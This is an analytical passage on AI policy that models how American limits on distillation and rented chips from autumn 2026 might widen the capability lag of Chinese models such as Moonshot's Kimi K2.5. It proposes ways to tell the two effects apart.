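In autumn 2026 American labs made their models harder to distil, and new American rules on rented chips took effect. If Chinese models then fell further behind, officials could cite this as proof that distillation had mattered, even though a chip shortage would slow the same companies. The table starts from a gap of 4 in the simple model and shows the effect of each change alone, then of both together. The chip shortage is assumed to cut the follower's own progress by a third.

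| Months after the change | Leak halved | Own progress cut by a third | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 24 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 9.6 |

The effects of less distillation and fewer chips are almost identical for the first six months. They differ clearly only after a year or two, and by then many other things will have changed.

Model outputs can partly replace chips, so chip limits make distillation more valuable, and a chip shortage does more harm when distillation is also blocked. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model can answer a hard question once and a Chinese team can reuse the answer in training. Lambert makes a similar point, and thinks it is much easier to get around a ban on using a model than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips.

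By Epoch AI's estimates, followers have had to train with much less compute than the leaders. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than six months after GPT-5's release. It used less than a tenth of the training compute, although Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, may have saved compute through better methods of its own, published research or distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. If it used distillation, the estimate for Kimi K2.5 would not include the compute that produced those answers.

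Moonshot reportedly expects a longer interval between major releases if it loses its rented chips, and that alone would raise its average lag. A follower's lag grows by a day each day until it releases a better model, so the average lag equals the gap on release day plus half the interval between releases. Lengthening the interval from six months to twelve adds three months, even if each new model is as close to the leaders on release day as before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. A slower release schedule could account for much of that lag, even if Moonshot learns as much from Claude or Gemini as it does now.

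Comparing followers' progress across skills would help separate the two causes. A chip shortage should slow a follower at nearly everything, while blocked distillation should hurt most in the skills the follower had been distilling from American models, such as agentic programming. Researchers could also compare companies. ByteDance reportedly does not distil rivals' models, so only the chip rule should affect it, though its size and its business abroad may change how much. Both comparisons require models that followers have trained entirely under both restrictions, and such models are unlikely to appear before early 2027.
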